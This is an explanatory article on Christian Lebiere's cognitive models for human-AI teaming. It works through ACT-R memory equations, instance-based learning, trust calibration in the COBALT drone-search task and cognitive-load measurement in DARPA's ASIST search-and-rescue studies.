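# Christian Lebiere on cognitive models for human-AI teaming, trust and theory of mind

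## How ACT-R and instance-based learning represent a person

Christian Lebiere is a research psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how people and intelligent machines can work as a team. Researchers in the field widely agree that people need a working model of the machines they deal with, so that they know what to expect. Lebiere holds that machines equally need a model of their human teammates, so that they can adapt to their preferences, abilities and limits. Researchers call this ability machine theory of mind, which means representing what a person knows or believes and predicting what that person will do. In *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024) propose building it from known mechanisms of human memory. Among other things, they require the model to fit an individual after very little data.

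Lebiere has a doctorate in computer science. According to UQAM's speaker profile, *Christian Lebiere*, he studied neural networks as a graduate student and helped develop ACT-R, the system he uses to build his models. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a computer implementation of a general theory of how the mind works. Researchers use it to model particular tasks, changing only the knowledge from one task to the next. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, give the example of a driving model. Salvucci, who built it, gave it knowledge about lanes, other cars and when to turn, and connected ACT-R's simulated vision and movement to a car simulator. With added knowledge about dialling a telephone, the combined model could predict how dialling affects driving.

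ACT-R's declarative memory holds facts and experiences as chunks, each a list of attributes and values. Its production rules are if-then rules that respond to the current contents of short-term storage, for instance by requesting a memory. Each chunk has an activation, a number for how available the memory is, which is higher when the person has used the memory often and recently. ACT-R descends from a 1973 model of human memory, and Ritter and colleagues judge that memory is still what it models best. This suits Lebiere's models of people, which rely almost entirely on that part. They also assume, as *Thinking About Thinking* (Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, 2022) states, that people do not decide what enters long-term memory, since storage happens as a side effect of whatever they are thinking about.

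### Deciding from remembered instances

A researcher can model decisions in ACT-R by writing the strategies by hand, but must then know, or guess, which strategies people use. Each strategy has its own production rules, and the model rewards the ones that succeed. *A Cognitive Modeling Approach to Strategy Formation in Dynamic Decision Making* contrasts this approach with memory-based models.

In *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*, Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) proposed a theory that represents experience as instances. Each instance stores a situation, the action taken and the outcome. An instance-based learning (IBL) model decides by recalling similar past instances and choosing the action with the best expected outcome. Behavior that looks like a strategy emerges as the model accumulates instances. The first demonstration used a simulated water purification plant,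 where people had to allocate limited resources under time pressure.

Repeated choice between two unmarked buttons is a much simpler task, and gives a cleaner test of whether a model can do without strategies. Erev and Barron had explained these choices with a model in which people switch among three strategies. In *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice*, Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin reran three of their problems with 60 participants for 400 trials each, and built an IBL model with about six generic production rules that recall the expected payoff of each button, press the better one and record what happened. In the second block of 100 trials, the model pressed the button with the higher average payoff 91, 65 and 53 per cent of the time on the three problems. The new participants did so 82, 61 and 50 per cent of the time, and Erev and Barron's participants 90, 71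 and 57 per cent. The gaps between model and people were mostly smaller than the gap between the two groups, so the three strategies were unnecessary, at least for this task.

### One decision, step by step

Take a person who must find a target on a screen and can call on an automated aid. The model starts from the features of the present situation and, for each action open to the person, looks for instances of that action in memory. It computes an activation for each instance $i$:

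$$A_i = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right) + \mathrm{MP}\sum_{k}\mathrm{Sim}(v_k, c_k) + \varepsilon_i$$

The first term covers practice and forgetting. In it, $n$ is the number of times the instance has occurred, $t_j$ is the time since the $j$th occurrence, and $d$ is the decay rate, which ACT-R modellers almost always leave at 0.5. At that rate, forgetting is fast at first and slower later. An occurrence 4 time units old counts half as much as one that is 1 unit old, and an occurrence 100 units old counts a tenth as much.

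The second term lowers the activation of memories from situations unlike the present one. The value of feature $k$ is $v_k$ in the remembered situation and $c_k$ in the present one. For a numeric feature, the similarity $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 0 for an exact match and falls linearly to −1 for the greatest possible mismatch. The mismatch penalty $\mathrm{MP}$, normally 1, scales the term. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is random noise centred on zero, which makes the same memory a little easier to retrieve at some moments than at others.

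Next the model converts activations into retrieval weights with a softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}}$$

$P_i$ is the weight of instance $i$, and the sum runs over all instances $j$ relevant to the same action. A low temperature $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to the most active instance, while a high one spreads the weight more evenly.

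The model then combines the outcomes of the remembered instances into one expectation, a step called blending:

$$V = \sum_i P_i\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the outcome stored in instance $i$ and $V$ is the expected outcome of the action. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021), in *SpeedyIBL*, use this form in their step-by-step algorithm for the theory. Lebiere's original version is more general: it looks for the value that differs least from all the remembered outcomes, counting each by its weight. For numbers on a linear scale that value is the weighted average above.

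Suppose the person has two memories of the aid, one of a search that took 3 seconds and one of a search that took 15, both from situations identical to the present one. Without noise, the first memory, used 1 and 4 time units ago, has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5) = 0.41. The second, used once, 16 units ago, has an activation of ln(0.25) = −1.39. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.86 and 0.14, so the blended expectation is about 4.7 seconds, compared with a plain average of 9.

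If the first memory came from a situation that differed as much as possible from the current one on one numeric feature, its activation would drop by 1, its weight would fall to 0.69 and the expectation would rise to 6.7 seconds. If the temperature were 0.25, as in the button study, the stronger memory would take almost all the weight and the expectation would be 3 seconds.

After computing an expectation for every action, the model picks the action with the best one, which for search times is the lowest. This rule has no randomness, but noise in memory makes the model's choices vary between close options, as people's do. Once the outcome is known, the model stores a new instance, and the next decision draws on it. If the person uses the aid and the search takes 15 seconds, the expected search time with the aid one time unit later is 9.2 seconds instead of 4.7.

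For a machine teammate, $V$ is the useful output because it explicitly estimates what the person expects. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021), for instance, compares $V$ with people's own ratings of an automated aid.

### What the modeller still has to choose

Modellers don't have to write strategies for an IBL model, but they must still decide what it stores in memory and what counts as similar. A model with an empty memory has nothing to blend, so modellers usually give it a few starting instances. In the button study, each button began with an invented payoff of 1,000, which made the model try both.

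The choice of features can matter a good deal. In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) modelled people playing an employee who steals data in a computer game. Players picked one of six computers, two of which were being watched. A warning might then appear, sometimes as a bluff, and the player either attacked or withdrew. An early model based this decision on both the warning and the computer's risks and rewards. It attacked closely watched computers less often than the players did, and lightly watched ones more often. The modellers noticed that the warning box covered the computers on the screen, so they let the final decision depend on the warning alone. This change is sensible, but it came from the modellers and their data, and the theory would have allowed either version.

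In *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, Gonzalez (2023) names the recognition of similar situations and the handling of feedback, especially delayed feedback, as the least developed parts of the theory. She also notes that researchers mostly test IBL models on the choices they predict and seldom on the mental process behind them. In *AIBL*, Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026) replace hand-picked features with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from text, images or records. This raises accuracy on machine-learning tasks by 6 to 17 percentage points over hand-specified IBL. The scores measure correct answers rather than agreement with people, so they don't show whether learned similarity would model a teammate better. *CoAX* (2026), a model of how people understand explanations of AI decisions, still uses hand-written strategies. It starts from IBL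 and adds a separate extension for each reasoning strategy identified in its preliminary study.

### From a general model to one person

An IBL model running on its own behaves as some person might, but probably not as the actual player would. Noise leads the model to a different choice from the player's early on, that choice brings a different outcome, and from then on the model and the player have different memories. Cranford and colleagues point out that the model would diverge further from the player as the game went on.

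Model tracing prevents this. The method comes from computer tutors, which used it to follow where a student's geometry work went wrong. On each trial, the IBL model first predicts what the person will do. The person then acts, and the program overwrites the action and outcome in the model's newest instance with the person's real ones. The next prediction therefore starts from the person's actual history. The model needs little data because its equations and settings can stay the same for everybody, and only the content of its memory has to be specific to the person. Lebiere later used the same method for players in a simulated search and rescue.

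The program can record a player's actions and outcomes but not their expectations, so Cranford and colleagues added knowledge tracing to infer them. If the model expected to gain from an attack and the player withdrew, knowledge tracing replaces the model's expectation with the penalty shown for that computer, on the assumption that the player expected to lose. This correctly changes the expected gain to a loss but only approximates its size.

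The traced model, run alongside the records of 100 players, matched their decisions 86 to 91 per cent of the time across four rounds. A program that always predicted an attack would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, since players attacked that often, and the model reached 83 per cent on the first trial, before it had traced anything. The traced models captured differences between people more impressively, with their overall attack rates accounting for 95 per cent of the variation in the players' own rates.

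The button task was harder. For 19 of 20 participants, the traced model agreed with their presses more often than expected by chance, given how often the participant and the model each pressed either button. But the average advantage over chance was only about four percentage points, and for six participants agreement was below 50%. Giving a model a person's history helps most when that history drives the person's choices, and there is little to predict when someone presses two nearly equal buttons almost at random.

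### How a bias can arise from experience alone

In the search example, one slow search can bias the model against the aid. Suppose the person can also search without the aid, which always takes 6 seconds. Before the slow search, the model's expected time with the aid was 4.7 seconds, so it used the aid. Afterwards the expected time is 9.2 seconds, so the model searches without it. Those searches add no new memories of the aid. As the existing memories age together, the expected time changes slightly but never falls below about 8.6 seconds. Without noise, the model therefore never returns to the aid, even if the aid would now find every target in 3 seconds.

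Economists and organisation theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed it as an alternative to the usual view that people and organisations avoid risk because of some trait. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the asymmetry arises because a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, whereas one who underrates it stays away and does not.

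Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin found the same effect in their button task. They gave 20 people a choice between a certain 11 points and a gamble that paid 21 or 1 with equal odds, which also averages 11. Both the people and the model took the certain option about 55 per cent of the time, although nothing in the model represents a dislike of risk. After a lucky run the model gambles more, so bad payoffs soon correct its high estimate of the gamble. After an unlucky run it gambles less, so its low estimate takes longer to correct, and meanwhile it chooses the certain option more often. This account predicts that the preference should fade as the history grows and a few recent payoffs matter less. The share of certain choices did rise above 60 per cent around trial 50 and then fall slowly back to half. The effect is modest, though *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, an experiment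 in which people repeated simple gambles hundreds of times, found it stronger than earlier research had suggested.

The explanation depends on what enters memory. When a task also reveals what the other button would have paid, the model of Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin stores both results, so it keeps learning about an option even while avoiding it. A different bias, in the data-theft game, also depends on what is stored. There the model stored its own expectation before each attack as well as the real result, so hopeful forecasts counted as further evidence for attacking. This produced a confirmation bias, in which players persisted after a loss, and an attack rate of about 79 per cent, similar to that of the human players. A version that stored only real results attacked about 49 per cent of the time. By contrast, Lebiere and colleagues left expectations out of memory in their 2024 search-and-rescue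 model. Modellers don't program these biases in directly, but their choice of what to store helps determine which biases appear.

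## Predicting when people rely on automation

People often stop using a machine after watching it fail, even if it is usually right. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, explain this with ordinary memory. Their IBL model of people deciding whether to use an automated search aid has no component for trust. In their account, people's expectations of the aid come to match its real reliability, a process called trust calibration, because they remember how earlier uses turned out. A year later, Lebiere and colleagues stated explicitly that trust calibration does not require a specialised cognitive mechanism.

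### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that someone else or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the observable act of using the machine. An operator may trust an automated system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. People can also rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

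In Lee and See's model, information about a machine shapes a person's beliefs, beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the machine. If circumstances allow, the person then uses it, and its performance supplies new information. The IBL model implements this loop but leaves out most of the surrounding influences that Lee and See include, such as personality, workplace, culture and reputation. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect. They also hold that trust is ultimately an emotional response, though reasoning contributes to it. Blaha and colleagues don't deny any of this, but they assume that direct experience has so strong an effect that a model of the loop alone can reproduce what people do.

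### The COBALT task

The data came from COBALT, a simulated drone-control task in which 16 people searched aerial images for a red circle. They could see only part of each image at a time, so they had to pan across it. Before each search they chose one of two helpers. The automated aid immediately showed an arrow, which pointed to the target on 70 per cent of trials and to a random place on the rest. A wrong arrow disappeared when the person reached the place it pointed to. The "Commander", presented as a human helper, was always right, but its arrow took five seconds to appear. Searches took longest when someone followed a wrong arrow and then called the Commander.

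The screen also showed transparency cues, which help a user judge whether the automation will be right. The cues were the age of the aid's data, from 1 to 36 hours, and the number of sensors that had detected the target, from one to three. The aid failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. People saw only the age, only the number, both as text, or both as a graphic in which each circle was a sensor and darker circles meant older data. With both cues, anyone who worked out the rule could predict every failure. With one cue, some failures looked random because they depended on the cue that was hidden. Each person completed 143 trials in each of the four conditions, 572 in all, in an order that varied at random between people. After each condition, they estimated how often the aid had been right.

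### How the model chooses

The model stores each trial as the cues shown, the helper chosen, whether the helper was right and how long the search took. It starts with three invented memories. Blaha and colleagues treat these as what a person might learn from the instructions and a few practice trials. In the first, with three sensors and data an hour old, the aid is right and the search takes 3 seconds. In the second, with one sensor and data 36 hours old, the aid is wrong and the search takes 15 seconds. In the third, with middling cues, the Commander leads the person to the target in 8 seconds.

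For each helper, the model blends the remembered search times into an expected time, and it picks the helper with the shorter one. Let $w$ be the share of retrieval weight that falls on memories of the aid being right. If later searches take as long as the starting ones, the expected time with the aid is

$$3w + 15(1-w) = 15 - 12w$$

This is below the Commander's 8 seconds when $w$ is above 7/12, or about 58 per cent. A model that weighted all its experiences equally would therefore expect a search of 6.6 seconds with an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, and would always use it.

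The cues change these weights. On the first trial of the number-only condition, without noise and at a temperature of 1, three sensors match the remembered success exactly and differ as much as possible from the remembered failure. The success therefore gets 73 per cent of the weight, the expected time is 6.2 seconds and the model picks the aid. With one sensor, the weights are reversed, the expected time is 11.8 seconds and the model picks the Commander. Two sensors are halfway between, which gives an expected time of 9 seconds. The model again picks the Commander, although the aid is usually right with two sensors, and only experience can correct this.

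The order of the aid's successes and failures also matters. Suppose the model has used the aid on ten trials in a row with identical cues, and the aid was right on seven. Ignoring the starting memories, if the three failures came first, the successes carry 80 per cent of the weight and the expected time is 5.4 seconds. If the failures came last, the successes carry 55 per cent, the expected time is 8.5 seconds and the model calls the Commander.

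After choosing the aid, the model decides whether to follow the arrow. For this second decision, it blends the aid's remembered reliability instead of the search times. The same calculation with no cues specified gives the model's overall estimate of the aid's reliability, which Blaha and colleagues compare with people's ratings.

### How closely the model matched people

Simply counting how often people used the aid would not show whether they used it at the right moments. Blaha and colleagues therefore use two measures:

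$$\mathrm{PPP} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \mathrm{NPP} = \frac{TN}{TN+FN}$$

Positive predictive power (PPP) is calculated from the trials on which someone chose the aid. $TP$ counts the trials on which the aid was right, and $FP$ counts those on which it was wrong. Negative predictive power (NPP) is calculated from the trials on which someone chose the Commander. $TN$ counts the trials on which the aid would have been wrong, so calling the Commander made sense, and $FN$ counts those on which the aid would have been right. Someone who ignored the cues would score about 0.70 on PPP and 0.30 on NPP, because the aid is right on about 70% of trials and wrong on about 30%.

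The table gives the figures that Lebiere and colleagues report for the model, with people's ratings for comparison.

| Cues shown | People's reliability rating | Model's reliability estimate | Model chose the aid | Model's PPP | Model's NPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.75 | 0.77 | 72% | 0.77 | about 0.48 |
| Number only | 0.74 | 0.80 | 67% | 0.79 | about 0.48 |
| Both, as text | 0.82 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
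| Both, as a graphic | 0.80 | 0.81 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The modellers used ACT-R's default parameter values rather than tuning them to these data, but the model still came close to people's average PPP in every condition and to their NPP with two cues. With one cue, its NPP was lower than people's. About half of its calls to the Commander were unnecessary, and people made fewer such mistakes. Blaha and colleagues suggest that people carried over what they had learned in other conditions, whereas the model treated each condition separately.

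The agreement on reliability is limited evidence for the model, because the aid's true reliability was 70 per cent throughout and almost any sensible way of learning would end up near that figure. Both the people and the model overestimated it somewhat, probably because they tended to choose the aid when the cues were good. When the model chose the aid, the aid was right 77 to 82 per cent of the time, which is close to the model's estimates. A simple running average of the same trials would presumably have produced similar ratings. The choices are stronger evidence, since they depend on how the model uses the cues.

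People were much worse at judging the arrow once they had chosen the aid. NPP for this second decision was about 0.25, so the arrow was right about three-quarters of the times they ignored it. The model roughly reproduced this pattern. People also varied widely, which Blaha and colleagues suggest may be because they used different strategies that the model does not represent.

### Moving between richer and poorer cues

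In their 2021 simulations, Lebiere and colleagues let the model keep its memories when the cues changed. Moving from two cues to one helped the model choose the aid more often (85 instead of 72 per cent of trials with age only, and 82 instead of 67 per cent with number only). Its calls to the Commander also became better targeted, with NPP rising from about 0.47 to 0.65 for age and from 0.49 to 0.74 for number. This makes it more plausible that people did better with single cues because of what they had learned in other conditions. A more direct check would compare people who did the single-cue conditions first with people who did them last, though 16 participants is a small sample for that.

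After moving from one cue to two, the model at first chose the aid almost 60 per cent of the time when the aid was about to fail, compared with about half the time if it had started with both cues. It had many memories from the one-cue display, and these took time to fade. After three blocks of 143 trials with both cues, NPP reached about 0.93, against 0.81 in the original simulation. Lebiere and colleagues present this as a lasting benefit of the earlier training, but the original simulation ran for only one block, so some of the gain may come from extra practice.

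### Failures at different times

Lebiere and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can interfere with the helpers only a limited number of times. In the random version, the attacker made the aid fail 10 per cent of the times when the model chose it and it would otherwise have been right, which lowered its reliability from 70 to about 63 per cent. In the early version, the rate was 30 per cent but only during the first third of the trials, so the number of extra failures was the same. In two other versions, the attacker encouraged over-reliance, either by making the aid unusually reliable early on or by making the Commander fail early on.

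| Disruption | Commander chosen, age only | Commander chosen, number only | Commander chosen, both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Random failures of the aid | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Same number of failures, early | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Aid more reliable early | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander fails early | 10% | 15% | 10% |

These figures are predictions, based on 20 runs of the model for each condition, and the paper did not test them on people.

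Failures in the middle third had much the same effect as random ones, so bunching does not explain why early failures were so damaging. Lebiere and colleagues' explanation is that the model has few successes to set against failures early on, so these failures have a large effect even though its memory favours recent events. The hot stove effect probably adds to this, because a model that has switched to the Commander learns nothing more about the aid. It would also explain why early failures by the Commander have such a large effect, since the model stops calling the Commander and doesn't find out that the Commander has become reliable again.

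The paper is inconsistent about how early failures affect the model's estimate of the aid's reliability. The text says the estimates fell significantly in all conditions, but the table of ratings shows them slightly above the undisturbed model's, at 0.81 to 0.83 compared with 0.77 to 0.81. The table fits better with the reported slight rise in PPP, since a model that uses the aid more selectively will remember more successes. The claim that early failures reduce use of the aid is therefore better supported than the claim that they lower its perceived reliability.

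### Whether this is a model of trust

The simulations show why reliance is a poor measure of trust. When the Commander failed early, the model's use of the aid with age cues rose from 72 to 90 per cent of trials, while its estimate of the aid's reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.69. An observer who measured trust by counting choices would have concluded that it had risen. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the wider field for measuring trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions, even though the two concepts are distinct.

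Asking people directly also has problems. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that many experiments still use one overall rating, although calibration concerns how trust compares with a machine's capability and how it changes with experience. The COBALT data include hundreds of choices but only four ratings from each person, and those ratings measure how often people thought the aid was right, which Lee and See would call a belief. Someone can believe that a machine is right 80 per cent of the time and still feel uneasy relying on it. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about trust, that memory of experience can account for what people expect of an aid and, in large part, for when they choose it.

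The COBALT model also treats the Commander as another source of arrows. In a study that Lee and See describe, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were delegating to another operator and others to an automatic controller, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. People's beliefs about how others saw them affected their delegation to the supposed human but not to the machine. The model has no mechanism that could produce this difference.

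Blaha and colleagues acknowledge that their result reveals little about life outside the laboratory. They held organisation and culture constant, so the experiment could not show whether these matter. It involved one task and 16 people, and Lebiere and colleagues say that the same data had guided the model's development.

### Later tests and rival models

In their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) criticize instance-based studies for often lacking empirical validation, especially in changing real-world settings. The criticism is fair for the disruption simulations, but less so for the original COBALT model, which Blaha and colleagues compared with people. They also object that predefined instances limit how well such models adapt. That seems overstated for a model that starts with three memories and adds one on every trial, although it would still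 struggle in a situation unlike any in its memory.

One of the studies they criticise, *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming* (Dong, Fang and colleagues, 2022), extends the approach to people who supervise driverless metro trains. In its task, a dispatcher decides whether an abnormal signal is dangerous, with advice from an imperfect support system, and rates their trust on a seven-point scale after every trial. This would give far more evidence about trust than COBALT's four ratings. The model uses the same equations as the COBALT model, with rewards and penalties as features. But the paper does not test the model against human data, and it leaves the experiment with professional dispatchers to future work.

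Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, put several other learning models to a much larger test. They reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship the students estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. In most conditions, the advice became more or less reliable without warning. The best model overall, in seven of eight conditions, was based on the delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new result:

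$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha(c_t - r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the estimated reliability after trial $t$, $c_t$ is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The winning version keeps a slow and a fast estimate, and outputs the fast one only when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one condition, the learning rates averaged 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the threshold was 0.31. If both estimates start at 0.75, one failure lowers them to 0.73 and 0.49, and the model still outputs the slow one. A second failure lowers them to 0.71 and 0.32, so the model switches to the fast one and its output drops from 0.73 to 0.32.

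This version beat three models that sample from memory, but none of those was an IBL model with blending. The closest one recalls a single experience at a time, whereas blending averages many. As Strickland and colleagues point out, a model that sampled enough memories and averaged them would behave like the delta rule, so their result does not count directly against Lebiere's approach. The strong influence of recent events in their data broadly supports his approach, but the differences between people are harder for it to explain. Depending on the condition, a model with no learning was the best fit for 7 to 47 per cent of the participants whose data clearly favoured one model, while the COBALT model gives everyone the same learning mechanism and settings.

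The ship experiments can't show whether early failures do lasting damage. Students found out on every ship whether the advice had been right, so they could learn about the aid even when they rejected its advice. In COBALT, choosing the Commander kept participants from learning about the aid.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predict people's trust ratings themselves. Their Bayesian model represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (This $\alpha$ is not the learning rate above.) Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount $w^s$ to $\alpha$, each failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$, and predicted trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For most people a failure adds more than a success. With the amounts Guo and Yang use in an illustration, 20 for a success and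 50 for a failure, trust in a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time settles at 0.48. The COBALT model does not need to give failures extra weight, because a wrong arrow loses 7 seconds compared with calling the Commander and a right one saves only 5.

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. To achieve this, it needed ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, as well as data from the other participants. Some people's ratings still differed markedly from its predictions. Guo and Yang also identified a separate group of four people who almost always reported very low trust. The COBALT model predicts choices from the cues on the screen and needs no ratings, so the two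 models' error figures are not comparable.

The two models do differ in how the order of successes and failures affects trust. In Guo and Yang's model, final trust depends only on how many successes and failures a person has seen, so ten failures at the start have the same effect as ten at the end. In the IBL model, recent failures weigh more if the person has kept using the aid, while early failures can do more harm if they lead the person to stop using it. An experiment could test both predictions by varying when the failures occur and whether people see how the aid would have performed on trials where they didn't use it.

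## Modelling individual teammates in DARPA's ASIST program

The COBALT model predicts how people in general will use one aid, but an AI teammate has to deal with particular people, who also depend on one another. Lebiere worked on this harder problem in Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's program page, *ASIST*, gives the aim as AI that can infer what its human partners want and know, predict what they will need and offer help that suits the situation.

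The program's artificial social intelligence (ASI) agents are software that watches a human team and, in the later studies, advises it. Six research groups built agents, according to Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*. Six more did social science research to improve the agents, and another ran the evaluations. Some of this research produced analytic components, modules that each compute one measure of the team for the agents to use. Lebiere and his co-authors supplied one that measures cognitive load.

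### The search-and-rescue task

The experimenters built a damaged building in the video game Minecraft. Players searched its rooms for injured victims and earned points by rescuing them before time ran out. Critical victims were worth more than regular ones but took longer to treat. The table shows how the rest of the task changed between studies. Its sources are Huang and colleagues (2023) for Study 1, Freeman and colleagues for Study 2, and *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) for Study 3.

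| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 57, each alone | 64 teams of three | 113 teams of three |
| Missions | Three of 10 minutes | Two of 15 minutes | Two of 17 minutes |
| Critical victims | Die after 5 minutes | All three players must gather to wake them | The medic needs a teammate nearby to stabilise them |
| Role of the agents | Inference and prediction | Inference and prediction | Advice |

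In Study 3, players also had to carry each victim to the evacuation point that matched the injury, and only the medic could identify the injury.

### Predicting one player's choices

A player who finds several victims early in a mission can treat them all on the spot, or treat the critical ones first and come back for the others. The first strategy avoids walking back, but some critical victims may die before the player reaches them. The second saves more critical victims, but the player may run out of time for the rest. In *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, Lebiere and colleagues argue that neither strategy is clearly better, so experience probably drives the choice, and they therefore use an instance-based learning (IBL) model.

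Each instance records the numbers of critical and non-critical victims in the room, the strategy chosen, the points gained and the time taken. For each strategy, the model blends the remembered outcomes into expected points and an expected time, then divides the points by the time. It picks the strategy with the highest rate. In Study 1, for example, a critical victim earned 30 points for 15 seconds of treatment and a non-critical one 10 points for 7.5 seconds. In a room with one critical and two non-critical victims, treating everyone earns 50 points in 30 seconds, or 1.67 per second. Treating only the critical victim earns 2 per second, so a model with accurate memories of such rooms would put critical victims first. After each prediction, model tracing replaces the model's choice and outcome with the player's.

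The model predicted about 85 per cent of choices correctly at first and 100 per cent after 20 to 25 decisions. Lebiere and colleagues compared it with two simple rules. A frequency rule, which predicts the player's most common past choice, came close to the model but improved much less with experience. A recency rule, which predicts that the player will repeat the last choice, did much worse and did not improve.

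Lebiere and colleagues give two reasons why the model was 85 per cent accurate before it had learned anything about the player. In a room with only critical victims, the two strategies lead to the same behavior, so either prediction counts as correct. Players also favored critical victims from the start, and the modellers had built the same preference into the model's starting memories by giving that strategy twice the expected rate of the other. When they removed the ambiguous cases and gave both strategies equal starting rates, accuracy began at chance but eventually reached the same level as before, which is better evidence of learning than the original figure.

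It is less clear whose choices these were. The paper describes teams of three making two runs and cites the plan for Study 2, but it reports results for three maps of varying difficulty on which critical victims expire halfway through. Those details match Study 1, so the data very probably came from people playing alone. The initial preference may have come from the training in Study 1, where the experimenters explicitly taught two-thirds of the players that critical victims were worth more.

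The paper does not state how many players made 20 decisions. Only choices made before the critical victims expired count, so some players may not have reached 20, and the perfect score may come from a small group. The success of the frequency rule also suggests that many players mostly kept to one strategy, which makes them easier to predict than people choosing between two nearly equal buttons. The model uses information about which victims are in the room, which the two rules lack. A simple statistical learner with the same information would have been a stronger baseline.

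One result does support the model's account of how players choose. Its predictions were least accurate when the two expected rates were close, and became more accurate as the gap grew, up to a plateau. One would expect this if players compare their estimates with some noise, since noise is more likely to change a choice when the estimates are similar. The frequency rule's accuracy depended much less on the gap.

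### Measuring the load on memory

A model that plays the whole game takes a lot of work to build. The analytic component needs only the part of ACT-R that deals with forgetting. A player who leaves a victim for later has to remember where the victim is and what remains to be done. If the memory has activation $A_i$, the probability of forgetting it is

$$P_i^{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau-A_i)/t}}$$

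Here $\tau$ is the retrieval threshold, the activation at which a person is as likely to forget as to remember (it is not the temperature in the earlier equations), and $t$ is the amount of noise. Dividing the probability of forgetting by the probability of remembering gives the odds of forgetting. Cognitive load is the sum of these odds over all $n$ unfinished victims:

$$\text{Load} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{(\tau-A_i)/t}$$

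If there are three victims and $t$ is 1, a memory exactly at the threshold adds 1 to the load, a memory one unit above it adds 0.37, and a memory one unit below it adds 2.72, for a total of 4.09. The weakest memory accounts for two-thirds of the load, so the measure can help an agent decide which victim to mention.

The component adds a victim to memory when a player first finds it and removes it after evacuation. Until then, treating the victim, moving it or marking its location counts as a rehearsal and raises the victim's activation. With $t$ at 1 and the usual decay rate, a marker placed 25 seconds ago cuts the load from a victim found 100 seconds ago to a third of what it would otherwise be. The measure may still understate the benefit of markers, because a player who can see the marker on a shared map has less need to remember the victim.

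Lebiere's group preregistered the hypothesis that teams would perform better if they used strategies that minimise cognitive load. Teams that marked victims' locations or moved victims to visible places such as central hallways scored higher, and teams that found victims but left more of their rescues unfinished scored lower. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the higher-scoring teams may simply have been more skilled overall, and an unfinished rescue lowers a team's score whatever the reason.

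In both runs, load correlated strongly with the number of victims left unfinished. It correlated about as strongly with the final score in the first run but only half as strongly in the second, perhaps because individual skill and teamwork had begun to matter more. The victims that teams never finished also had a higher average probability of being forgotten.

Part of the link between load and errors is built into the measure. Load is a sum over unfinished victims, so a team that leaves many victims unfinished tends to have a high load even if it remembers them all. A neglected victim also gets fewer rehearsals, which raises its calculated probability of being forgotten. Testing whether the memory equations add anything would require comparing the load measure with a plain count of unfinished victims, and the paper reports no such comparison.

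In runs where an ASI agent advised the team, the correlation between load and errors largely disappeared. Lebiere and colleagues suggest that the agents used the component to prevent errors that high load would have caused. If agents sent reminders specifically when load was high, the correlation would weaken. But no group of teams had the same agent without the component. Bendell and colleagues note that all the agents in Study 3 had access to the same data and components, and used the components to varying degrees. The agents also sent many other kinds of message, any of which could have changed how teams worked. The runs with and without agents may also have come from different studies, and the task changed between studies.

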